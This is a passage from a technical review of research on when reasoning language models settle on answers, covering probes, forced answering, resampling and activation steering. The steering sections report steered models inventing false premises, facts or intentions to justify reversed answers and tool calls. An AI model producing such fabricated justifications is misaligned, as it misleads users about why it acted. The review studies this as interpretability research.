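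Xu and colleagues found an early signal on general-knowledge questions, as Boppana and colleagues had. But on almost every task, reading the answer from the first few tokens was less accurate than letting the same model answer without any reasoning. Xu and colleagues concluded that the early signal was a rough guess, not the result of a worked-out plan.

Decisions can also become decodable late in tasks other than puzzles. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that can act or abstain. A probe's AUROC for the coming decision stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, compared with 0.631 for a classifier that saw only text, and reached 0.976 at the end. *Why2Speak* warns that a probe at that point may be reading information the model has just written down, so its success cannot show that the information was present before the reasoning began.

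### Doubts in the text

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", which might reflect a real change in the answer they are likely to give or might only be a habit of style. Boppana and colleagues used the monitor to mark reconsiderations, sudden realisations and corrections. They then compared responses in which the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout with the rest.

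On MMLU-Redux, R1 produced 0.020 of these turning points per step in the confident responses and 0.045 in the rest. For GPT-OSS the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The rates differ by only about a factor of two, although the paper's summary describes turning points as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that roughly one in seven of its turning points came from a confident response.

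Difficulty could explain much of the association. A hard question may lower the probe's confidence and also make the model more likely to write "wait", even if the two never happen at the same time. A better test is whether the probe shifts at about the time the doubt appears. The researchers looked for changes of 20 percentage points in the probe's confidence in its leading answer and checked the next ten steps for reconsiderations. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as in windows without one. This pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the written doubts tended to come before the shifts. The results also changed with the length of the window and the size of shift required.

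In the monkey experiments, forced choices and interrupted trials provided firmer checks on a decoded reversal. A language-model counterpart to the forced choice might be a question that leaves the model nothing to reconsider. Any large shift in the probe's output on such a question would count as a false alarm.

### The next word or the final answer

Just before a model writes a name, its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce it. If the name is also the model's final answer, a probe trained to find the answer may only be detecting the next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two by choosing moments when the next word differs from the final answer.

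They gave two small models logic puzzles with several named candidates and kept the responses that ended correctly. From each response that named a wrong candidate before the right one, they took the hidden state just before the first wrong name. They then trained two probes of the same form on these states, one to predict the name about to appear and the other to predict the final answer.

The probes have different chance levels. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. Han and colleagues subtracted the appropriate chance level from each accuracy and compared what remained:

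gap = [accuracy for next name − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy for final answer − 1/K].

The table gives chance levels, averaged over the puzzles, in brackets.

| Model | Next name | Final answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.58 |

In the first model, the probe could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before, but had fallen back to 0.389 two tokens afterwards. If the probe were reading a settled decision held in every state, its accuracy should not fall as soon as the model had written the name.

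The hidden states may have contained information about the answer despite the probe's low accuracy. To measure the probe's sensitivity, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct candidate to the states. In Qwen3.5-4B, a tenth of the full dose raised accuracy to 0.317 and a thirtieth raised it to 0.249, both above the observed 0.221. A natural signal could have been weaker still, or in a form the probe could not read.

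Other work finds that hidden states contain little information about distant words. Xu and colleagues trained probes to predict upcoming tokens, counting a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy exceeded 50 per cent only for the next two tokens, except on tasks with a repetitive structure. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline built from word frequencies. A successful prediction does not necessarily show that the model has a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the later tokens, although the model has no need to plan them.

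### Words as movements

Movement preparation causes the same difficulty in monkeys, so experimenters had the monkeys report the same judgement with different actions. Han and colleagues did something similar by finding places where the next word and the eventual answer point to different candidates.

The confusion may be more common in a language model, because each word is an action and one response may name every candidate several times. Suppose a model favours A throughout but writes a sentence about B before returning to A. If a probe had learned to decode the name the model is about to write, its output would switch from A to B and back, which a researcher might mistake for two changes of mind.

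In an exploratory test, Han and colleagues replaced the model's hidden state before it named one candidate with its state before it named another. The model then named the second candidate in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 8.6 per cent when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent with no replacement. The swap could therefore change which candidate the model named next without changing its conclusion, although the model's later reasoning may have corrected the effect of the swap.

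### A case where the final answer dominates

Some answer probes detect more than the word the model is about to write. Han and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with attention probes that could look back over the whole text. They used every position in the reasoning where an option letter appeared within the next 64 tokens and the first such letter differed from the final answer. The probe for the final answer was 63 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, and the probe for the next letter was 23 points more accurate.

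The probe could read the final answer before the model had mentioned any option letter, at 40 points above the baseline. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct one 11.5 per cent. It was therefore predicting the model's choice rather than solving the question independently. The result supports Boppana and colleagues' finding that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question can be readable early.

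The size of the difference is harder to interpret. The final answer stays the same throughout a response, while the next letter keeps changing, so the final answer is an easier target for a probe that averages over the text. The model, task, positions and probe also differed from those in the puzzle experiment, and any of them could have reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by running each of two models on both tasks, but this failed because the probes for the next name did not train reliably on the puzzles.

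A probe's accuracy may depend on how many tokens it covers, because a short window could miss the token at which the model settled on an answer. In an earlier test with a 7-billion-parameter version of R1, Han and colleagues used a probe that covered only the last 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, it predicted the final letter 29.4 per cent of the time, barely above the 26.7 per cent achieved by always guessing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues' probe, which had no such limit, averaged 64 per cent over all positions on a model of the same size.

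### Predicting success

Another kind of probe predicts whether the model's answer will be right. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) had Qwen3-8B answer 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard, and trained a linear probe on the hidden states of the first four reasoning tokens. The probe predicted eventual success with an AUROC of 0.84. David took this as evidence that the model assesses its chances of success almost immediately.

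A probe could do well by recognising hard questions. The model solved 85.1 per cent of the easy problems and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones, so easy problems account for 73 per cent of its successes and only 18 per cent of its failures. If a predictor knows nothing but which group a problem came from, and ties count as half, its AUROC is

0.73 × 0.82 + ½(0.73 × 0.18 + 0.27 × 0.82) = 0.77.

When David analysed the groups separately, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 on easy problems and 0.72 on hard ones, but problems also vary in difficulty within each group. David had only one answer per problem, so he could not compare a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem. He also cut off each response at 512 tokens, so some of the failures may have been attempts that might have succeeded with more tokens.

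Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, formalises the objection. If λ is the fraction of success–failure pairs in which both answers are to the same question, then

overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions).

With one answer per question, λ is zero, and the score depends entirely on comparisons between different questions. Bulut rebuilt David's experiment using public data with 256 answers to each problem from a 7-billion-parameter version of R1. The probe's overall AUROC after four tokens was 0.849, close to David's result, but within questions it was 0.496, no better than chance. In a separate set of 192,315 responses, Bulut predicted each outcome from how often the model's other attempts at the same question had succeeded. These predictions reached an AUROC of 0.873 without using the response's text or hidden states.

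The within-question AUROC is the same kind of measure as choice probability, because both hold the input fixed and so remove what the input alone could predict. An experimenter who knows the motion coherence can likewise predict fairly well whether a monkey will be right, without recording any neurons or knowing which way the dots moved.

Some information about the individual attempt may remain. When Bulut trained a probe on differences between attempts at the same problem, its AUROC reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. Most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems. In two of those, the failed answers were much shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

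Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a stronger effect in a small model that runs its layers four times for each token. On logic questions, a probe read the first 48 tokens of answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, it scored the correct one higher in 74 per cent of 73 pairs. It succeeded mainly when the incorrect answer would reach its conclusion first, so it may have been detecting how soon an answer would conclude. A language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, and Kirin did not find a clear within-question effect on grade-school mathematics.

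Predictions made late in a response have similar alternative explanations. Furuya and Tanimura found that their measure of hidden-state movement still predicted success among responses of similar length, but token count was a competitive predictor. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a correctness probe still rated many failed responses as likely to be right at their final step. The probe made this error more often when the model lacked the capability to solve the problem than when it nearly succeeded.

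Even a perfect success probe would not reveal the model's choice. If it predicts failure on a question with four options, the model could still choose any of the three wrong ones. A choice probe can predict with near certainty that the model will answer B without indicating whether B is right. The two predictions nearly coincide when a model rarely makes mistakes, which is why the model's wrong answers in Han and colleagues' study were so informative.

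### Controls for a probe

When a probe succeeds, the hidden states may contain the property it reports, or the probe may have learned to work the property out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, devised control tasks to tell these apart. For a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, they gave each word a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. The labels had no linguistic meaning, so they reasoned that only the probe itself could learn them. They defined a probe's selectivity as

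selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 97 per cent on the real task and 70 on the control task has a selectivity of 27 points. Another that scores 98 and 93 has a selectivity of only 5, so the first gives better evidence about the hidden states despite its slightly lower accuracy. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Linear probes were often more selective than small neural-network probes with similar accuracy.

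*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its prompting method scored 74 per cent on a control task, although other tests suggested that the method itself added little. Hidden states usually identify the current word, which is enough to look up a random label attached to it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe or train the probe. Transmitting the labels takes more bits when the probe has to memorise them than when the property is easy to extract.

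Random labels remain common in studies of reasoning, but they test less there than in studies of individual words. A probe can memorise random labels for words, because the same words recur in the training and test data. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), for example, instead assigns a random letter from A to D to each question. One question's letter gives no information about another's, so even a very powerful probe should score at chance on new questions. Boppana and colleagues' attention probe scored 28 per cent after training on random labels, and they concluded that their ordinary probe was reading out the answer without doing extra computation. The test could expose some errors in the procedure, but a probe that could solve the questions itself would also have passed it.

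Newer controls therefore compare the probe with specific alternatives. *Excess Separability* (2026) requires comparisons with both random labels and the strongest classifier researchers can build from surface differences in the text. Bulut asks for a comparison with a predictor that is given only the question, or for comparisons within one question. Han and colleagues add the next word as a second target.

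Failed probes need controls too. When Han and colleagues looked for the model's upcoming answer in hidden states at the end of MMLU prompts, their first probe could not detect even an answer signal they added themselves, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative. A redesigned probe recovered the added signal 88 per cent of the time at a tenth of the full dose, but identified the model's own answer only 26.6 per cent of the time (chance was 25 per cent).

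## Stopping, resampling and steering language models

If a probe gives option B a 90 per cent probability halfway through a chain of thought, the most direct check is to make the model answer at that point. In forced answering, a researcher cuts the reasoning short, adds an end-of-reasoning marker and an opening such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and lets the model complete the sentence. Peixoto and colleagues did much the same when they switched off the dots and made the monkey choose. A monkey can answer only once per trial, but a researcher can cut the same chain of thought after every sentence and compare the answers. Unlike a probe, forced answering needs no training examples, and it works for answers that a probe with four outputs cannot express, such as a number or a search query.

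However, the interruption can affect the answer. The added words push the model to give an answer when it might have kept deliberating. The model can also keep working on the problem as it reads them. A model that answers correctly when interrupted was able to answer at that point, but it may not have settled on that answer before the researcher asked.

### A sudden jump to a stable answer

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced three open-weight models to answer after each sentence of their reasoning about mathematics, logic and science problems. They recorded pᵢ, the probability each model gave to its preferred answer after sentence i. They called the sentence with the largest increase, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, the commitment boundary.

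The jump is defined as the largest increase in a response, so every response has one, even if its readings rise gradually. In GPT-OSS 20B, the evidence for a sudden change is that the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and most readings lay close to either the starting level or the final one.

Probabilities can make a steady change look abrupt, though. Suppose three sentences each add 4 to the log odds of an answer, taking them from −6 to −2, then 2, then 6. The probability rises from 0.2 per cent to 12, 88 and 99.8 per cent. The second increase is 6.5 times as large as either of the others, although all three sentences contributed equally. The measured jumps therefore show that a few sentences produce most of the shift towards an answer, but not necessarily that a single sentence does.

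Depending on the task, the boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the reasoning tokens in a Gemma 4 model and after 43 to 68 per cent in GPT-OSS 20B. From then on, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in every response, even when the model wrote that it was rechecking its work.

To test whether the text after the boundary mattered, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics and forced the model to answer again. In one condition they cut the reasoning off at the boundary and altered numbers before it, and in the other they kept all the reasoning and altered only numbers after the boundary.

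| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged, altered before the boundary | Answer unchanged, altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The model could withstand errors after the boundary more easily, because it could still read an intact derivation before them. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28 per cent of the answers. On those trials the model had not committed in the strict sense, since new information could still change its choice. Similarly, in Wang's attractor network, strong contrary motion can reverse a choice that weak contrary motion would not.

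Before the boundary, some responses passed through other confident answers. These responses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. When the model attempted the same problem twice, it tended to pass through the same temporary answers. These temporary answers could be hypotheses that the model considered and rejected, or intermediate results, which would recur because both attempts had to calculate them.

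### Answers that never change

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, also made the model answer after every sentence of its reasoning, but included questions it could answer without reasoning. The four tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with numeric answers, writing a search query and choosing one tool from a set. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same from before the first sentence to the end of the reasoning. The smoothed figures ignore brief switches.

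| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, smoothed | Range across models, unsmoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% | 67% | 50–68% |
| Numeric answer | 19% | 24% | 8–31% |
| Search query | 54% | 63% | 54–88% |
| Choice of tool | 98% | 99% | 87–99% |

The paper reports that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32 per cent of questions overall, but that figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Leaving out tool choice and weighting the other tasks by number of examples raises the smoothed rate to about 43 per cent. The rate is 76 per cent for mathematics.

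Reasoning can also be useful without changing the answer. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the option with the highest probability. If that option's probability rises from 35 to 98 per cent, the recorded answer stays the same, even though the model has gone from a weak preference to near certainty. If two options are almost tied, a tiny change in probability is enough to switch the answer. Qwen3-4B made an average of two brief switches per multiple-choice question, which smoothing removes on the assumption that they are noise.

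Models wrote about half of their reasoning after the last switch, which Datta and colleagues interpret as explanation after the decision. But a process that never commits would give a similar figure. Suppose a running total starts at zero and moves up or down at random for a fixed time, with no bound, and its sign at any moment is the answer. By the arcsine law, the last change of sign comes halfway through on average, and in the first tenth on a fifth of trials. Yet new evidence can change the answer until the end. The last switch can also be identified only in hindsight, because a model that has just switched might switch again.

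Stopping early is a more practical test. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the current forced answer matched the eventual one, and stopped the reasoning when the probe's confidence was high. This saved about 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B and lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Scalena and colleagues obtained similar savings with a probe for the commitment boundary. On one mathematics benchmark, stopping at the first positive reading kept 89 per cent of the model's full accuracy and saved 39 per cent of the tokens. Waiting for five consecutive positive readings kept 98 per cent of the accuracy and saved 26 per cent of the tokens. Much of the later text is therefore unnecessary for the answer, but stopping after a single confident reading is often too early.

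### An answer that disappears and returns

In long addition, a model's forced answer can become less accurate as the reasoning proceeds. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model, saved after successive stages of training. Dalton made each version answer partway through its own reasoning or that of another version. The models could often give the right sum before any reasoning, but their accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps and recovered only near the end.

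The model could probably still do the sum. If it has just written that the tens column gives 12, asking for the final answer may produce 12 or another partial result. Forced answering would then understate what the model could work out from the question and overstate how much its leaning had changed.

Dalton counted a model as committed once its forced answer was correct and remained correct at every later point tested. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 18.8 per cent of responses in any combination of versions met this definition, and 80 per cent of the way through, at most 44.4 per cent did. Because the definition requires a correct answer, a model that had settled on a wrong sum would count as uncommitted.

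These commitments may come later than the ones Scalena and colleagues found because the studies selected different problems. Scalena and colleagues discarded every response in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so they could not have seen a correct answer disappear and return. Addition also produces many intermediate numbers that resemble answers, while choosing a tool produces few partial results.

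Dalton also trained probes to decode the carries in each sum. Just before the reasoning began, when the models could often give the right sum, the probes were right 71 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55 to 57 per cent for always guessing the more common value. Two thirds of the way through the reasoning, when forced answers were often wrong, the probes' accuracy fell to 57 to 61 per cent, little or no better than guessing. Probes for the answer's digits did no better than guessing at either point, so the experiment does not show a probe decoding one answer while the model gives another.

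### Running the model again from the same point

Forced answering measures which answer the model would give immediately, while restarting the model many times from a saved state and sampling each token afresh measures which answer it is likely to reach if it continues. For example, a model halfway through a sum might give a wrong answer if forced but reach the right one in 95 of 100 continuations.

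Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied this method to GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. They generated one response, then returned to each token, substituted the likely alternatives and completed the text repeatedly from each. If p(w) is the probability that the next token is w, and o(w) is the fraction of continuations from w that end in answer A, the probability of A before that token is

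o = Σ p(w) o(w), summed over the possible tokens w.

One of their examples is the question of who the British head of state is. If the model writes that the year is 2024, it will probably answer King Charles, and if it writes 2021, Queen Elizabeth. Suppose it writes 2024 with probability 0.75 and 2021 otherwise, and then answers King Charles with probability 0.92 after 2024 and 0.04 after 2021. Before the year appears, the probability of King Charles is 0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.70. Once the year appears, the probability rises to 0.92 if it is 2024 or falls to 0.04 if it is 2021. A probe applied just before the year could at best give an estimate of 0.70, because the model has not yet sampled the year.

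A decision variable defined this way is calibrated by construction, apart from sampling error. It also has no predictable trend. If the model samples the next sentence of responses that now have a 70 per cent chance of ending in A, their average chance of ending in A stays at 70 per cent. A decision variable based on forced answers, however, can rise and fall predictably, as it did in the addition task.

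In one response, the most likely outcome was the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. The distribution of outcomes then abruptly concentrated on another actress, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test for abrupt changes and found them in many responses, sometimes at punctuation marks or other tokens that seem unrelated to the answer. If a comma can determine the outcome, the model may not have planned its answer in advance. The researchers suggested that it effectively decides as it draws each token.

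Resampling takes a lot of compute. Generating 30 completions for each of three likely alternatives at every position in a 300-token response would require 27,000 runs. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs by resampling whole sentences. They measured a sentence's importance by how much the distribution of final answers changed when the model wrote something else in its place. In two small reasoning models, sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty mattered more than those that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact. A plan may not contain the answer, so forcing the model to answer immediately after it could miss much of the plan's influence.

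A sentence can also seem unimportant because the model can recover its content from elsewhere. Dalton found that preventing the final version of Olmo from reading the sentence in which it applied a carry disrupted the sum about as much as blocking a random sentence. The previous sentence often stated the same carry. Blocking both sentences cut accuracy from 92.9 to 53.6 per cent, while blocking a random pair cut it to 78.6 per cent.

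If every continuation ends in the same answer, the model is unlikely to change its answer on its own. A user's correction might still change it, because the continuations include only text that the model is likely to write.

### Reading and shifting an answer before the reasoning

Steering changes a model's hidden states directly. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used it to test whether models choose an answer before they write any reasoning. They gave five small instruction-tuned models yes-or-no questions on four topics, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each topic, they averaged the hidden states from just before the reasoning, separately for questions the model answered "yes" and "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. They used the difference, w, as both a probe and a steering vector.

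The probe predicted the model's answer with an AUROC above 0.9 for most combinations of model and subject. It did worse on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where reasoning generally helped the most. The larger Gemma 2 model answered 87.8 per cent of the questions about anachronisms correctly. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, a predictor based only on the correct answers would have an AUROC of about 0.88. The probe reached 0.999, so it also predicted the model's mistakes.

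To reverse an answer, Cox and colleagues changed each hidden state x in one layer to

x′ = x + αw,

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. A large push in any direction can damage a model's reasoning, and a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question will reverse half of its answers. The random vectors did approach 50 per cent at high strengths, but w always reversed more answers, especially in the larger models.

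The written reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. One steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made a sentence about him seem plausible. In other responses, the model stated true premises but drew the opposite conclusion. A language model classified 200 of the reversed responses and judged that 108 had both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow from them.

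### Choosing whether to use a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment with two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each had to decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before either model produced its first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted its decision with an AUROC above 0.90 on two benchmarks. The AUROC dipped early in the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end.

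The probe was applied across different requests, some of which had no suitable tool, so it could have done well by detecting whether a tool matched the request. Bulut raised the same objection to probes of success. The probe's early prediction agreed with its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time, but many changes could still have occurred during the reasoning.

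The researchers then steered the models towards or away from using a tool. They report reversals in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows the rates at the strongest setting, with 100 examples in each cell.

| Model | Benchmark | Steered away from a tool | Steered towards a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
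| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues used a vector of similar size that separated true from false statements in a different task. It reversed no decisions, which makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. This is stronger evidence than a random vector provides, because the model uses the true-false direction for something.

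When steering reversed a model's choice, the text that followed often justified the new choice. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song when the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music, but under steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the text changed. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B use a tool on When2Call, and they classified 53 of those as inventing facts or intentions to support the call. When steering stopped Qwen3-4B from using a tool, its reasoning usually became longer and more hesitant. The classifying models were told which response had been steered and in which direction, which may have influenced their classifications.

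### Was there a decision to reverse?

A reversal does not prove that the model had already decided. In the earlier drift-diffusion example, a monkey that sees 12.8 per cent coherence to the right chooses right on 97 per cent of trials. If an experimenter could reverse the drift throughout each trial, the monkey would choose left on 97 per cent. Almost every choice would flip, even though the total starts at zero and the monkey has made no decision before the dots appear.

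Both steering experiments resemble this example, because the researchers kept adding the vector while the model generated text. Cox and colleagues also added it to the tokens of the answer, and acknowledged that this might have directly influenced the choice of words. Their vectors often pointed towards general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. Adding such a vector may change how the model evaluates the evidence, as electrical stimulation of area MT does in monkeys.

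Steering reversed fewer of Qwen3-4B's choices on When2Call when Esakkiraja and colleagues turned off its reasoning. Reversals fell from 49 to 18 per cent when they steered away from tools, and from 62 to 29 per cent when they steered towards them. If the model had decided before reasoning and then only justified its choice, turning off the reasoning should have made little difference. The drop is also consistent with steering that keeps pushing the model as it generates text. With reasoning on, the vector acted over many more tokens, and the model could read the text it had written under the vector's influence. That text may have helped to produce the new choice instead of merely justifying it.

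*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) separates these two routes in a different task. The researchers steered models to write more positive or negative descriptions, then measured the effect on a later choice. A model's preference still shifted when it reread the steered text without steering, so the words alone were enough. The preference also shifted when the researchers took text written without steering and applied the steering vector only while the model processed it, so hidden states can affect a choice even when the words contain no trace of the intervention. The same test on tool use would show how much of a reversal passes through the written reasoning.

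A better test of commitment is to leave the early state alone and supply contrary evidence. Cox and colleagues did this by replacing a model's correct reasoning with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, the models changed their answers in 52 to 78 per cent of cases. Dalton gave models complete but incorrect worked solutions to ten sums that they could solve without reasoning. One version followed the error all ten times, and another seven times.

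These models usually leaned strongly toward an answer before they reasoned, and they often kept that leaning without contrary reasoning. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But contrary text can reverse the leaning in most cases, so it is a bias, however accurately a probe reads it.

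### When steering fails

A failed steering attempt is also hard to interpret. Dalton pushed the hidden state along the direction that separated a carry of 1 from a carry of 0, and measured whether the model became more likely to give the sum with the changed carry. The effect was no larger than that of random vectors. Probes could partly decode the carry before the reasoning began, but the model might not use that direction, or might represent the carry in several places. Dalton also changed only one token in one layer at a time, which is a much weaker intervention than steering throughout a response.

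Models can also correct for steering, much as monkeys can compensate for silenced neurons. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that a steered model sometimes stops, announces a fresh start and recovers. Disabling a set of internal features linked to self-correction reduced these restarts by 25 per cent. The measure counted only explicit restarts, so it would miss unannounced recoveries. Steering's success also varies from case to case, and is partly predictable. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), a classifier used hidden states from the first few tokens, with and without steering, to predict whether steering would work. It scored about 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

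Cox and colleagues had almost no success in steering GPT-OSS 20B, even on anachronisms, where the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9. They suggested that models trained to reason rely more on what they write than on an early leaning. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Esakkiraja and colleagues could steer Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models. They left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering experiments because it sends each token through only some of its component networks, called experts, and they thought this design required a different technique. Cox and colleagues' steering may therefore have failed as much because of the method as because of how the model decides.
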